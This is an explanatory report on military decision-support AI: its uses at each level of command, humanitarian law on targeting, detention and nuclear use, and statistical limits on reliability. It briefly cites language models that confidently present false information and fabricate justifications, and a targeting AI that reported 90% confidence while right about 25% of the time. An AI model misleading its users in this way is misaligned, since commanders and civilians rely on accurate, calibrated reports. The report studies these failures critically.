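# Safeguards for military decision-support AI across operational domains and levels of command

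## What military decision-support AI does at each level of command

A military decision-support system is software that gives analyses, predictions or recommendations to a person, who then decides. Armed forces have used such tools for decades. Older ones, such as a tool that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, follow rules written by programmers and always return the same output for the same input. Newer ones use artificial intelligence (AI), which here mostly means machine learning, where software derives its own rules from large sets of examples. A machine-learning system classifies an object as a missile because it resembles the things that people labelled "missile" in the training data. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, describes a range of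 uses. They include helping people decide whom or what to attack, whom to detain and for how long, and which strategy to follow, as well as predicting what the adversary will do next.

Unlike a decision-support system, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone activates it. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, distinguished the two by the use of physical force, on a panel whose proceedings appear in Woodcock's *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (2023). A decision-support system's output has no effect until a person acts on it.

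The distinction between decision support and an autonomous weapon is less clear in practice than on paper. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes how the US Army's Maven Smart System automatically passes target data and fire orders to artillery units once a person approves them. The human step between the software and the gun may therefore be a single approval. The paper also notes that the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems of the 1980s could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically if operators switched that mode on. The same equipment supports a decision when the mode is off and fits the definition of an autonomous weapon when it is on.

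A human is "in the loop" when the system takes no action until a person initiates or approves it, and "on the loop" when the system acts while a person monitors it and can stop it. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), a review from the University of Southern Denmark, points out that neither term indicates whether the person judges well or has time to judge at all. It also cautions that the word "support" presumes that the software strengthens the user's judgement, which would have to be shown.

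### Who uses it, and how long they have

Military writers divide war into three levels. At the tactical level, units fight engagements. At the operational level, headquarters plan campaigns, which link engagements. At the strategic level, national leaders set the aims of the war.

| Level | Typical user | Typical decision | Time usually available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Air-defence operator, artillery officer | Whether to fire on an approaching aircraft, and with what | Seconds to minutes |
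| Operational | Commander and staff of a corps or of a theatre's air forces | Which targets to strike over the coming days, and in what order | About 72 hours for planned air strikes; much less for targets that appear suddenly |
| Strategic | Head of government, defence minister, most senior commanders | Whether to use force, and to what end | Days to months for a plan; minutes after warning of a nuclear attack |

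The 72-hour figure comes from US doctrine on the cycle for planning air strikes, and the others are rough orders of magnitude. They still show that people at higher levels of command do not always have more time to decide. A head of government may deliberate for weeks about entering a war but have less time to respond to a missile warning than a planner has to choose a bomb.

Tactical users mostly want a quick answer about something nearby. In air and missile defence, they want to know which objects in the sky pose a threat and which friendly units can intercept them. On the ground, a commander may ask which weapon suits a target, given its location, the civilians around it and the rules of engagement (the orders governing when troops may use force). In his ICRC study, Arthur Holland Michel cites estimates that software could cut the time needed to find and analyse a target from hours to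 minutes, and some shorter tasks from minutes to seconds.

Operational staffs have more time and far more paperwork. They nominate targets, which means proposing objects or people for attack before anyone has approved them. They also compare courses of action, which are candidate plans for the commander. Vestner (2023), in *From Strategy to Orders*, expects AI to have its largest near-term influence on planning, because planning is slow and staffs run out of time to explore options. He describes a US Army program that takes a rough plan, fills in the detailed tasks and tests whether the result is feasible.

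Decision-support AI can also help with logistics. American artillery units report their stocks and forecast their ammunition needs up to 72 hours ahead, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say these reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Planners then reconcile them by voice, email and chat. Software that keeps one current picture of stocks, trucks and roads is mostly harmless compared with software that proposes targets. But errors in supply data can indirectly affect the use of force, because the shells each battery has on a given day limit which attacks are possible.

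Little has been published about what military decision-support AI does at the strategic level. Vestner lists possible uses in nuclear command and communications, missile defence, cyber operations, forecasting how other states will behave and simulating an ongoing war. Strategic warning, the detection of signs that an attack is coming, draws on several of these. He also notes that states had not said publicly how they use or intend to use AI for military strategy, and Nadibaidze and colleagues, writing in September 2024, still found few details. The concern at this level is escalation, an intended or unintended increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict.

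Some uses do not fit neatly into one level. Intelligence analysis takes place at all three. Detention may start when a soldier at a checkpoint acts on a face-recognition match, and end months later when a senior officer decides whether to release the prisoner.

### Saying what is there, and saying what to do

For some purposes, the kind of output matters more than the level of command. Situation assessment means using a system to identify what is there or what is happening, without proposing an action. The ICRC contrasts two messages about the same vehicle. One classifies it as an armoured fighting vehicle, while the other gives 85% confidence that it is an enemy battle tank and a threat, and recommends striking it with long-range artillery. The second message gives the officer an identification, a judgement about danger and a choice of weapon all at once.

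On a panel recorded by Woodcock, Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales, argued that assessment is much easier for current systems than selecting actions. Software that finds objects in satellite images hands its results to people who can still catch an error before anyone acts. Software that selects actions leaves people much less opportunity to do so. It is also harder to test, because it needs a model of each action's consequences and the number of situations to check becomes enormous. Prediction lies between the two. A forecast that a convoy will turn north doesn't recommend an action, but no one can check it against a photograph. The ICRC urges particular caution with tools that predict or recommend.

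Distinguishing intelligence systems from target-nominating systems is useful because it shows how many human judgements remain between the software and the strike. However, *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) points out that both kinds of system can make the same mistake, equally badly, and differ in how much weight their output carries. Which category a system belongs to depends on how the headquarters uses it as well as on what the manufacturer built. In a headquarters with standing orders to destroy command posts, for example, labelling something a "command post" is already most of a recommendation to strike it.

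Wood and colleagues mainly object that the term "AI" lumps together software with quite different weaknesses. An image classifier sorts pictures, or parts of pictures, into categories such as "tank" or "truck", and it may fail on vehicles or weather unlike those in its training data. A data-fusion platform merges many data feeds into one view of a situation. Their example, MetaConstellation, made by the American company Palantir, combines data from satellites, radar, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts, and can alert users when conditions they have set are met. An error in any feed may pass into the merged view, for instance if speech-analysis software flags a harmless local expression as suspicious.

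Language models generate text from patterns learned from very large bodies of writing. Staffs can use them to draft briefings or query a database in plain English. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that such models can present false information confidently and fabricate justifications for it. Products increasingly layer all three types of system, so a commander who reads a well-written paragraph about a vehicle may be reading a language model's summary of a fusion platform's output, which was itself based on a classifier's uncertain identification.

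### One strike through the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is a series of overlapping stages that runs from a commander's objectives, through finding, checking and approving targets, to the attack and the assessment of damage. The example below is invented. Its outline is based on a use case in Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and its timetable follows the American air tasking cycle as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe it.

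The commander sets objectives 72 to 60 hours before the day of the strike. To delay an enemy brigade, the commander orders the staff to disrupt its headquarters. Software has already had some influence on this decision, because the map shows the brigade where a fusion platform has placed it, and a forecast puts its attack three days away. If the forecast is wrong, the commander will misjudge how urgent the strike is.

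**Finding and nominating the target, 60 to 36 hours.** The system combines intercepted calls between enemy officers, a satellite image of vehicles under netting beside a farmhouse, and villagers' posts about military traffic. It lists the farmhouse as a probable command post with 85% confidence, fourth in a ranking of thirty sites. The software shapes the commander's view in three ways. It narrows several hundred candidate sites to thirty, and the commander will probably never hear of the rest. It labels the farmhouse a command post, though a field hospital or a decoy could leave the same traces. It also reduces the evidence to one number, which is less reliable than it looks if the villagers' posts are a week old or all repeat one rumour. To find that out, an analyst needs the data's provenance, which is the record of where each piece came from, how old it is and what has been done to it.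 An analyst checks what the system displays and nominates the farmhouse.

**Choosing weapons and aircraft, 48 to 18 hours.** The software pairs munitions with available aircraft and offers three strike options, each with a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the civilian harm the attack would cause. For a small bomb at night, the estimate is one civilian death. That figure depends on an assumption about who sleeps in the neighbouring houses, and it is too low if families from the next village have moved in since the last survey. The software doesn't show the option of watching the farmhouse for another day, which might establish what it is, unless someone thinks to ask. The commander, with a legal adviser, approves the small bomb.

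**Orders, 18 to 12 hours.** Software drafts the air tasking order, which assigns every flight for a 24-hour period, along with its call signs, frequencies and refuelling plans. This work is tedious, and a machine may well do it better. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that staffs have kept target lists in separate spreadsheets and slides that become inconsistent, and that these errors can kill civilians or friendly troops. But the commander now sees a finished document that no longer shows the 85%.

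Shortly before take-off, new intelligence suggests that the vehicles are about to leave. The strike moves from deliberate targeting, which follows the planned cycle, to dynamic targeting, which handles targets that arise or change too late for that cycle. The targeting officer asks the system for options that use only aircraft already in the air, and it returns one. That option uses a bomb with a larger blast radius, and the new estimate is five civilian deaths. The commander has minutes to weigh the greater harm against the chance that the headquarters escapes. The information on both sides of that comparison comes from the same software, including the report that the vehicles are leaving. The commander approves the strike, and the aircraft attacks.

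During assessment, software compares images from before and after the strike and marks the command post as destroyed. The images can show that the building is gone, but not that it was a command post. If nobody checks, the building, actually a farmhouse, enters the records as a confirmed command post, and a later system may be trained on that false record.

A human was in the loop at every step of this story, and no weapon moved without approval. The weak point is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, who ran no experiment of their own, expect it to be worst when a system combines several analytical steps into one recommendation and events move fast. The change of plan fits that description fairly well. The ICRC observes that when software merges steps that separate people used to carry out, the user's decision can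 shrink to whether to trust the system. The commander could have questioned the blast radius or the estimate, but questioning the label would have meant reopening work that other people had done two days earlier.

### Three kinds of safeguard

A technical safeguard is a feature of the software itself. In the discussion that Woodcock recorded, Pavlin mentioned one example, a mechanism that flags when the system's output may be less reliable than usual, for instance because conditions have changed. At the farmhouse, such a flag might indicate that the classifier was trained on few images of camouflaged vehicles in snow.

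A procedural safeguard is a rule about who may use the system, when, and with what checks. CSET recommends that commanders decide when, where and in what context their units may use a decision-support system, and adjust these limits as conditions and their tolerance for risk change. The commander in the invented example could have allowed automated collateral damage estimates in open country and required a new human survey in any village that had taken in displaced families.

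Training safeguards prepare the people who use the system. CSET proposes that operators involved in lethal operations pass a role-specific examination before they qualify to use it. A targeting officer who had failed to ask about the age of the villagers' posts in an exercise would be more likely to ask at the farmhouse. The safeguards also depend on one another, since a reliability flag does little for an officer who has never learned what it means, or who understands it but has only ninety seconds left to decide.

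## Legal and ethical analysis of which decisions must stay human

The commander approved the farmhouse strike, but lawyers who study decision support also ask whether the person who approves an attack has made the judgements that the law requires. That law is mainly international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war and rests on the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols. It has no rule specifically on AI. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) accepts that soldiers may use software to inform their decisions, but holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and must answer for that determination. Software has no legal duties, so it cannot fulfil them on a person's behalf. How much this leaves for software to do depends on the decision.

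### Attacks on people and objects

Three rules in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, matter most here. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives such as a headquarters. The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule of precautions requires planners to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose the weapons and timing that cause the least civilian harm. They must also call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm excessive.

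A classifier can help with distinction by finding a rifle or the outline of a tank. On the panel that Woodcock recorded, Neil Davison of the ICRC called such an output a "technical proxy" for the legal judgement. A tank has much the same outline whether its crew is fighting or surrendering, and the law protects a crew that surrenders. A man with a rifle may be a policeman or a farmer. Davison also objected to targeting men for being a certain age and carrying weapons in a certain area, which is not a lawful basis for attack. A model trained on data from such strikes would reproduce the unlawful practice.

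Confidence scores do not solve this problem. The software assigned 85% confidence to its identification of the farmhouse as a command post, but the Protocol sets no percentage at which a house becomes a target. It requires attackers, in case of doubt, to presume that a house is not serving the enemy's military. Klonowska asked on the same panel whether false positives are the same as collateral damage. In law they are different. If a system nominates 100 buildings at 85% confidence and the figure is accurate, about 15 of them are civilian, and the attackers would aim at those 15 believing they were military. The proportionality rule does not excuse this, because it deals with harm incidental to an attack on a real military objective. Whether the attackers broke the law depends on what they did to check each building and what they could reasonably have believed.

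The proportionality rule compares expected civilian harm with expected military advantage, and a collateral damage estimate covers only part of the first. A forecast of five civilian deaths leaves out injuries and damage to homes, which also count as harm, and it contains nothing about military advantage. An attack expected to kill five civilians might be lawful if the target is a headquarters about to direct a major attack, but it would very probably be unlawful if the target is one parked truck. There is also no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the same information, and people can honestly disagree about the answer.

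A commander who sees only an average of five deaths cannot tell whether about five people will die nearly every time, or whether there is a nine in ten chance that nobody dies and a one in ten chance that fifty people do (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 50 = 5). In the second situation, another hour of watching might reveal whether the fifty people are there, so the duty to take precautions becomes the pressing one.

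Precautions also depend on which options reach the commander. An attack that passes the proportionality test is still unlawful if a smaller bomb or a later strike was feasible and would have achieved the same result with less harm. At the farmhouse, the software offered three ways to strike but did not include waiting as an option. The ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), which deals with attacks on civilian infrastructure, describes in general terms how AI shapes what decision-makers can anticipate, compare and justify beforehand, and so changes the facts on which they base a legal judgement.

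Armed forces put numbers on civilian harm before they had AI. One example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs more senior approval. The value has no bearing on whether the strike is lawful. *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, warns that such numbers come to overshadow humanitarian considerations, and that the speed and scale of AI will make this worse. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) similarly warns that protection for civilians will gradually weaken as states treat probabilities as substitutes for legal assessment. Both warnings are predictions about habit, and they seem plausible because it is easy to mistake an estimate below the cut-off for permission to strike.

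Proposed limits differ in strictness. The ICRC would let armed forces use target recommendations if users check them against all other intelligence reasonably available and never rely on them alone. It would prohibit systems that feed target profiles directly into weapons that attack people autonomously. Guyot and Moyes (2026) go further in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, written for the campaign group Article 36. They call on states to stop basing target recommendations on AI until new international rules exist, and they want those rules to prevent AI from serving as the primary basis for life-and-death decisions.

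Either limit would need a strict definition of a check, one that requires a source the software didn't use. An analyst who compares the farmhouse label only with the intercepts and posts from which the software derived it learns little about whether the label is right.

### Detention

The Fourth Geneva Convention lets an occupying power intern civilians only for imperative reasons of security, and it gives them a right of appeal and periodic review. The authority therefore has to judge whether each person is currently dangerous enough to justify internment. The ICRC adds that decisions about whether and how long to hold someone involve age, health and other individual circumstances, and that only human authorities can properly make these decisions.

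A risk score is a proxy for that judgement because it is based on how often people with similar records went on to do something. The records are skewed because an army may find out whether a prisoner it released returned to fighting, but never finds out what the prisoners it kept would have done. If the training data instead record whom earlier patrols arrested, the model reproduces the patrols' suspicions, including any prejudice against a village or an ethnic group.

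The ICRC asks users to check recommendations against other intelligence, as in targeting, and asks authorities to keep direct contact with detainees. This contact is practical as well as humane, because a guard who talks to a prisoner may notice an illness, a mistaken identity or a brewing conflict that is not in any database.

The ICRC's *We cannot let AI be deployed on battlefield without oversight and regulation* includes detention with targeting among the decisions for which software can produce recommendations in seconds. Few detention decisions need to be made that quickly. Even after a hurried arrest, the officer who reviews the case the next morning has time to interview the prisoner. A wrongful detention is also easier to reverse than a strike, provided someone re-examines the case instead of just rerunning the same score.

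### The resort to force

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. A leader considering force in self-defence must judge whether an attack has happened and whether force is necessary to stop it. On a contested reading of the law, an imminent attack also qualifies. Much of this judgement concerns the adversary's intentions. Software can detect tanks moving towards a border, but an exercise and an invasion may look alike until late in the build-up.

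Assaad and Williams (2026), in *Technology and tactics*, argue that AI adds complexity to an already hard decision. The two engineers at the Australian National University knew of no AI system that leaders use for this purpose, except indirectly through intelligence, so they reasoned from an imagined one. Some of its models scan sensor data for departures from peacetime patterns, such as missile launches or heavier traffic on strategic routes. Others look for oddities in intelligence, news reports and transcripts. Together they produce a threat analysis, which goes to the leader and to a set of planning models that suggests how to use force. The planning models learned about enemy movements from civilian data, presumably gathered in peacetime.

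The authors identify three sources of complexity:

- **Interaction between parts.** A wrong label in the training data can distort the threat analysis, which then distorts the proposed plan. Because causes and effects are not proportionate or close together, investigators may struggle to find where the error began.
- **Opaque software.** Users cannot readily follow how the models reach their outputs, so they may trust them too much or too little. Training can correct this only if someone can reproduce the conditions of use, and nobody can rehearse the outbreak of a particular war.
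- **Speed and scale.** AI spreads faster than regulators can respond, and it draws on data from many places. Those data arrive with different delays. A recommendation may combine a sensor reading from a minute ago with a report from last week as though both described the present.

Because the system is imaginary, the paper can identify ways that errors could reach a leader, but not how often they would. Some of these predate machine learning. The paper cites the Petrov incident of 1983, in which a Soviet officer judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false. The problem with training data is more specific to AI. Models trained on peacetime data would be least reliable in a crisis, when a leader would most want help.

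Assaad and Williams conclude that humans should always decide on the resort to force, and that handing the decision to a machine would not relieve anyone of liability. They also want trained experts to review the safety of any such system before a government adopts it. Rejecting the system should be an option, and there should be agreed triggers for a new review. An independent regulator, perhaps modelled on those for nuclear technology, could check the review. It would need access to the most secret advice a government receives, which few governments would grant willingly.

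### Nuclear use

In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally violate humanitarian law, but it reached no conclusion on extreme cases in which a state's survival is at stake. A leader warned of a nuclear attack would have to judge whether the attack was real, who had launched it and whether any response could be justified, and a track on a warning display is evidence only on the first question.

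Several nuclear-armed states have publicly promised to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing such a decision. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision itself. According to The Tribune's *India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans*, India stated the same principle at the UN and acknowledged that AI in nuclear command raises "real questions".

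The promise has less support when it becomes a collective demand. The UN General Assembly passed *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in the command, control and communications of nuclear weapons, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among the nine opponents. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singaporean research school RSIS, notes that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained. The votes show that these governments would not accept this text, even though a General Assembly resolution would not have bound them. They don't show that the governments want machines to order a launch, since three of the opponents had made the 2022 promise.

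The promises leave open how AI may be used in most of the process leading to a launch decision. A president could personally order a launch based on an AI-generated warning, with a few minutes to check it, and still comply with the wording that Biden and Xi used. The 2022 promise might cover early warning because it includes actions that inform the decision, but governments can disagree about which actions are "critical". A declaration by the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons explicitly mentions early-warning systems. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reported that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference that adopted the declaration.

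According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Artificial intelligence*, early warning matters because, if AI speeds up a crisis, leaders may feel compelled to authorise a response before they understand what is happening. The ICRC proposes the strictest limit, never incorporating AI decision-support systems into nuclear command and control. This could exclude even an AI system that only analyses satellite data for a warning centre, depending on where command and control begins.

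### Whether the law sets a speed limit

Davison asked the panel whether humanitarian law sets a speed limit on decisions. No treaty specifies a minimum time. The argument for a limit is indirect. The law requires people to judge, and judging takes time, so a process that leaves no time to judge cannot comply, even if its outputs happen to be correct. The ICRC therefore recommends "tactical patience", or deliberately slowing down at chosen points. ICRC observations on Holland Michel's study cite US Army guidance from 2016 that already included this as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

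Such a limit would have to vary, because the law requires only feasible precautions. An air-defence crew facing an incoming missile has seconds, so more deliberation may not be feasible. Planners with 72 hours can't make that argument. The farmhouse commander is a harder case. Waiting might have meant losing the target, but that is different from being unable to wait.

A widely cited figure from the 2026 war between the United States and Iran is a thousand strikes in 24 hours, which an article in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, converts to about 86 seconds per decision. That calculation holds only if one person makes every decision in turn. Fifty teams working in parallel would have 72 minutes for each strike, and staffs may have examined some targets months earlier. To judge whether an armed force went too fast, an investigator would need to know how long qualified people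 spent on each target and what they could check in that time.

### The case for relying on existing law

Opponents of new limits can start from points that the ICRC accepts. Humanitarian law already applies to every tool of war. Commanders are criminally liable if they knowingly order an unlawful attack, or if they knew, or should have known, that subordinates were committing war crimes and did nothing. Both rules still apply when commanders use software. Commanders have always relied on analysts whose reasoning they could not fully inspect, and nobody concluded that the analysts had taken over the decision. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) reports broad agreement that the law permits people to rely on automated tools for parts of their legal judgements, within limits.

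The argument is stronger still where civilians are concerned. Attackers must consider the information reasonably available to them. If software can find families in a house that a tired analyst marked as empty, a commander who refuses to use it may be failing in that duty. The ICRC itself suggests tools that track civilian populations, recognise protective emblems such as the red cross, and help planners choose less destructive weapons. It also notes that some states already use computers to estimate civilian casualties. A broad halt to AI-based recommendations could delay such tools and leave commanders with older maps and more guesswork.

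This is a good argument for software that supplies information about civilians, but a weaker one for software that produces targets faster, because more accurate strikes can still kill more civilians in total if an army carries out many more strikes. If it halves the expected civilian deaths per strike but carries out four times as many strikes, the expected total doubles.

Command responsibility is also a limited safeguard. Blanchard and Bruun describe a "many hands" problem, in which designers, programmers and users all contribute to an outcome. A contractor may enter a false label, an analyst may pass it on, and a commander may trust it in good faith because the system was approved. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so perhaps none of them is guilty. The state would still be responsible for an unlawful attack, but its later payment or apology gives the commander little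 reason to check the label beforehand. Existing law can require people to exercise judgement without ensuring that they have the time, training and records they need to do so.

### Reviewing software under the rules for weapons

States can impose such conditions early through a weapons review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that develop or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC wants states to include decision-support systems that are part of a weapon system or of the process for using one. Reviewers would have to consider how people behave when using the system, including automation bias, and repeat the review whenever a force modified the system or found a new use for it.

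An obvious objection to requiring legal weapons reviews for decision-support systems is that they are not weapons, since they injure nobody until a person acts. Commanders also act on maps and weather forecasts, which nobody reviews as weapons. Blanchard and Bruun think it is unclear how far the review obligation extends and note that states have yet to address this systematically.

The ICRC's reply relies on the words "means or method", treating software integrated into a weapon platform as a means of warfare and software that influences how forces use weapons as part of a method. This reading is convincing for a system that ranks targets and matches them with bombs, because adopting it changes how an army attacks, but it would be strained for a database of truck parts. The ICRC asks states to consider reviews, at least as good practice, for the wider group of systems involved in decisions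 to use force or to detain, so it does not have to classify a detention database as a weapon.

A review could reveal that a target profile is unlawful by design, such as one covering armed men of a certain age, or that an interface never offers the option to wait. It could not prevent a commander from carelessly approving a strike two years later. The treaty obligation also does not bind the United States or Israel, which have not ratified the Protocol, although American policy requires legal reviews of weapons and Directive 3000.09 adds requirements for autonomous ones.

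### "Could we" and "should we"

A lawful strike may still be a mistake. War on the Rocks describes British targeting practice, in which a legal adviser considers "could we strike within the law?" and a policy adviser considers "should we?" The article gives the example of an enemy commander responsible for many coalition deaths, whom intelligence has located in a compound. The identification is firm, the collateral damage estimate is within the limits, and he is about to leave for an unknown destination. But the compound is close to an important cultural site, and he is in contact with a faction secretly exploring a ceasefire. Killing him would almost certainly end the talks.

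Software might estimate the civilian deaths and perhaps the chance of finding him again, but it has no neutral way to weigh the people he may kill next month against the people a ceasefire might save. Someone has to choose how much each outcome matters and accept responsibility for the choice. Jurriaan van Diggelen, a researcher at the Dutch organisation TNO, made a similar distinction on the panel that Woodcock recorded. He argued that a system can calculate the safety of troops or the effectiveness of a mission, but a person must decide how much of one to give up for the other.

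The War on the Rocks article nevertheless favours using more AI at this stage, as a critic. The critic could find precedents, point out what allies would object to, or challenge each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. This is compatible with the ICRC's principle, because the software would give the human more to consider. But its output would also take time to read, and a commander could come to defer to the critic as readily as to the system it criticises.

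Legal reasoning can establish that a commander must judge proportionality, but questions about how people and machines behave require measurement. Examples are whether officers who see an estimate of five deaths judge differently from officers who see no estimate, how often a label with 85% confidence is correct, and whether language models tend to escalate in simulated nuclear crises.

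## How reliability changes from sensor readings to strategic forecasts

A label with 85% confidence is correct 85% of the time only if the software performs in the field as it did in testing. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) describes an experimental US program that didn't meet this condition. The program did well on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile. When the sensor's angle and the number of missiles changed, it was right about 25% of the time but still reported 90% confidence. "It was confidently wrong," Major General Daniel Simpson said, according to Military Times. One general's account of one test can't establish how common such failures are, but it shows that confidence can stay high when accuracy falls sharply, so officers can't rely on the score to detect the problem.

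### Scope and data

CSET offers commanders a framework that covers a system's scope (what its developers built and tested it to do), its data, and how people use it. On scope, the most general danger is a context shift, where the situation differs in an important way from the training data. Models that predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. A model that finds flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston might not find them in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. Such shifts are routine in war because the enemy has reason to hide, move and imitate.

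A tool can also end up outside its intended scope when it moves between levels of command. CSET gives the example of a language model that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer, who knows enough to spot an invented detail or a missed indicator, while a senior commander reading the same summary usually doesn't. In the other direction, a model built for strategic investment decisions may contain expert assumptions that a staff in the middle of a battle has no time to examine.

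Military data are often skewed. Units with poor communications report their positions late or not at all, while one busy sensor may flood the system with reports from a single area. A map made from those reports shows the most activity in the area that sensor covers. Some enemies also hide better than others or plant false evidence, so the force that looks smallest may only be better hidden than the rest.

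Data on the events that matter most are scarce. Analysts can collect enormous numbers of social media posts, but the uprisings those posts are supposed to predict number in the hundreds at most. When there are so few cases, CSET considers traditional intelligence analysis more valuable than AI, because analysts can draw on a richer understanding of each case.

Some uncertainty would remain even with unlimited data. After enough tosses of a fair coin, an observer knows very precisely that it lands heads half the time but still can't predict the next toss. CSET compares guessing an enemy's next move to a game of rock, paper, scissors. An enemy is harder to predict than a coin in one respect, because it has a reason to change its plan if it suspects that someone has predicted its attack.

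### Physical laws and human choices

CSET's most useful distinction for comparing decisions is between predictions that follow from physical laws and predictions of what people will do. Once a ballistic missile's engine has burned out, gravity and air resistance largely determine where it will land. Engineers understand both and can check their calculations against test launches. Weather also follows physical laws, and meteorologists have huge amounts of data from the same atmosphere they are forecasting, but their forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead. An uprising depends on opinions that no sensor can measure directly. CSET therefore wants extra scrutiny of any prediction that lacks both well-understood physics and directly applicable data.

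Militaries have long used models that fail this test. Campaign models such as THUNDER and STORM combine physical calculations with historical statistics and assumptions about behaviour. CSET cites research showing that few tactical or operational models outside physics have ever been adequately validated. It still thinks such models can help staffs structure a decision and challenge a commander's assumptions, a much more modest use than forecasting who will win.

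The wording of a forecast matters too. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, an earlier version of the framework, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) contrast "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a statement that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators. They prefer the second because it describes a record and leaves the prediction to the reader. It would be better still if it included the number of cases. If unrest followed in nine of ten cases, for example, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

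Human behaviour is sometimes more regular than CSET assumes, which makes the distinction matter less. Armies follow doctrine, supply convoys keep timetables, and a tank brigade without fuel can't attack even if its commander wants to. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that AI depends on orderly institutions, and that militaries are more likely to use it in such settings than in open conflict. A forecast of a barracks' fuel consumption may therefore be quite good, even though it depends on what people do. Estimates based on physics can also mislead when an enemy interferes, for example by jamming a radar, deploying decoys or building a warhead that manoeuvres on the way down.

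Most military tasks combine both kinds of question:

| Task | Easier to establish | Harder to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking aircraft | Position, speed and height over the next few seconds | Whether the aircraft is hostile and what the pilot intends |
| Tracking ships | Position and course over the next hour or so | Identity, if the crew sends a false signal or none, and purpose |
| Tracking satellites | Orbit, until the operator fires a thruster | Why the operator moved it |
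| Identifying people in cities | That a person or phone was at a certain place | Whether the person is a fighter |
| Cyber operations | That a computer received certain traffic | Who sent it and why, and where the effects of a response would spread |

Ships are relatively easy to detect because they are large, slow and surrounded by water. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), which takes maritime surveillance as its first use case, calls for high detection rates and acceptable false alarm rates in defined conditions, and for the system to warn the user when a result is ambiguous. These requirements are sensible for finding a ship, but meeting them wouldn't establish why a fishing boat is near a naval base.

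Level of command is only a rough guide to reliability. Tactical systems are used more for physical questions and strategic systems more for questions about intentions, but both kinds of question arise at both levels. A soldier may have to judge whether a man on a roof is a lookout, and a head of government may need to know where a missile will land. The same missile warning supports a good estimate of the impact point but a poor judgement about whether the launch was deliberate.

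### When most nominations are wrong

Even a good classifier produces mostly false nominations if real targets are rare enough. Suppose software examines 10,000 objects, of which 1% are military. If it catches 90% of the military objects and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it produces 90 correct nominations and 495 false ones.

| | Objects | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Military | 100 | 90 |
| Civilian | 9,900 | 495 |
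| Total | 10,000 | 585 |

Only 90 of the 585 nominations are correct, or about 15%. The manufacturer could still truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, because the software judges 9,495 of the 10,000 objects correctly. A program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. People tend to overlook how rare something is when they are looking for it, a habit that *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) calls base-rate neglect.

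By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a flag is correct are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the tool is to flag a true case than a false one. A tool that flags 90% of true cases and 5% of false ones has a likelihood ratio of 18. If the odds beforehand are 1 to 99, a flag raises them to 18 to 99, or a probability of about 15%. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies this rule to tools that American courts use to predict violent re-arrest.

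At a base rate of 1%, the likelihood ratio must reach 99 for a flag to be right half the time, and 891 for it to be right 90% of the time. Software that catches 90% of military objects can therefore wrongly flag at most about 0.9% of civilian ones to meet the lower standard, and about 0.1% to meet the higher one. Recalibration could make the software display an accurate 15%, but it wouldn't help meet either standard because, as Pollanen proves, it leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged.

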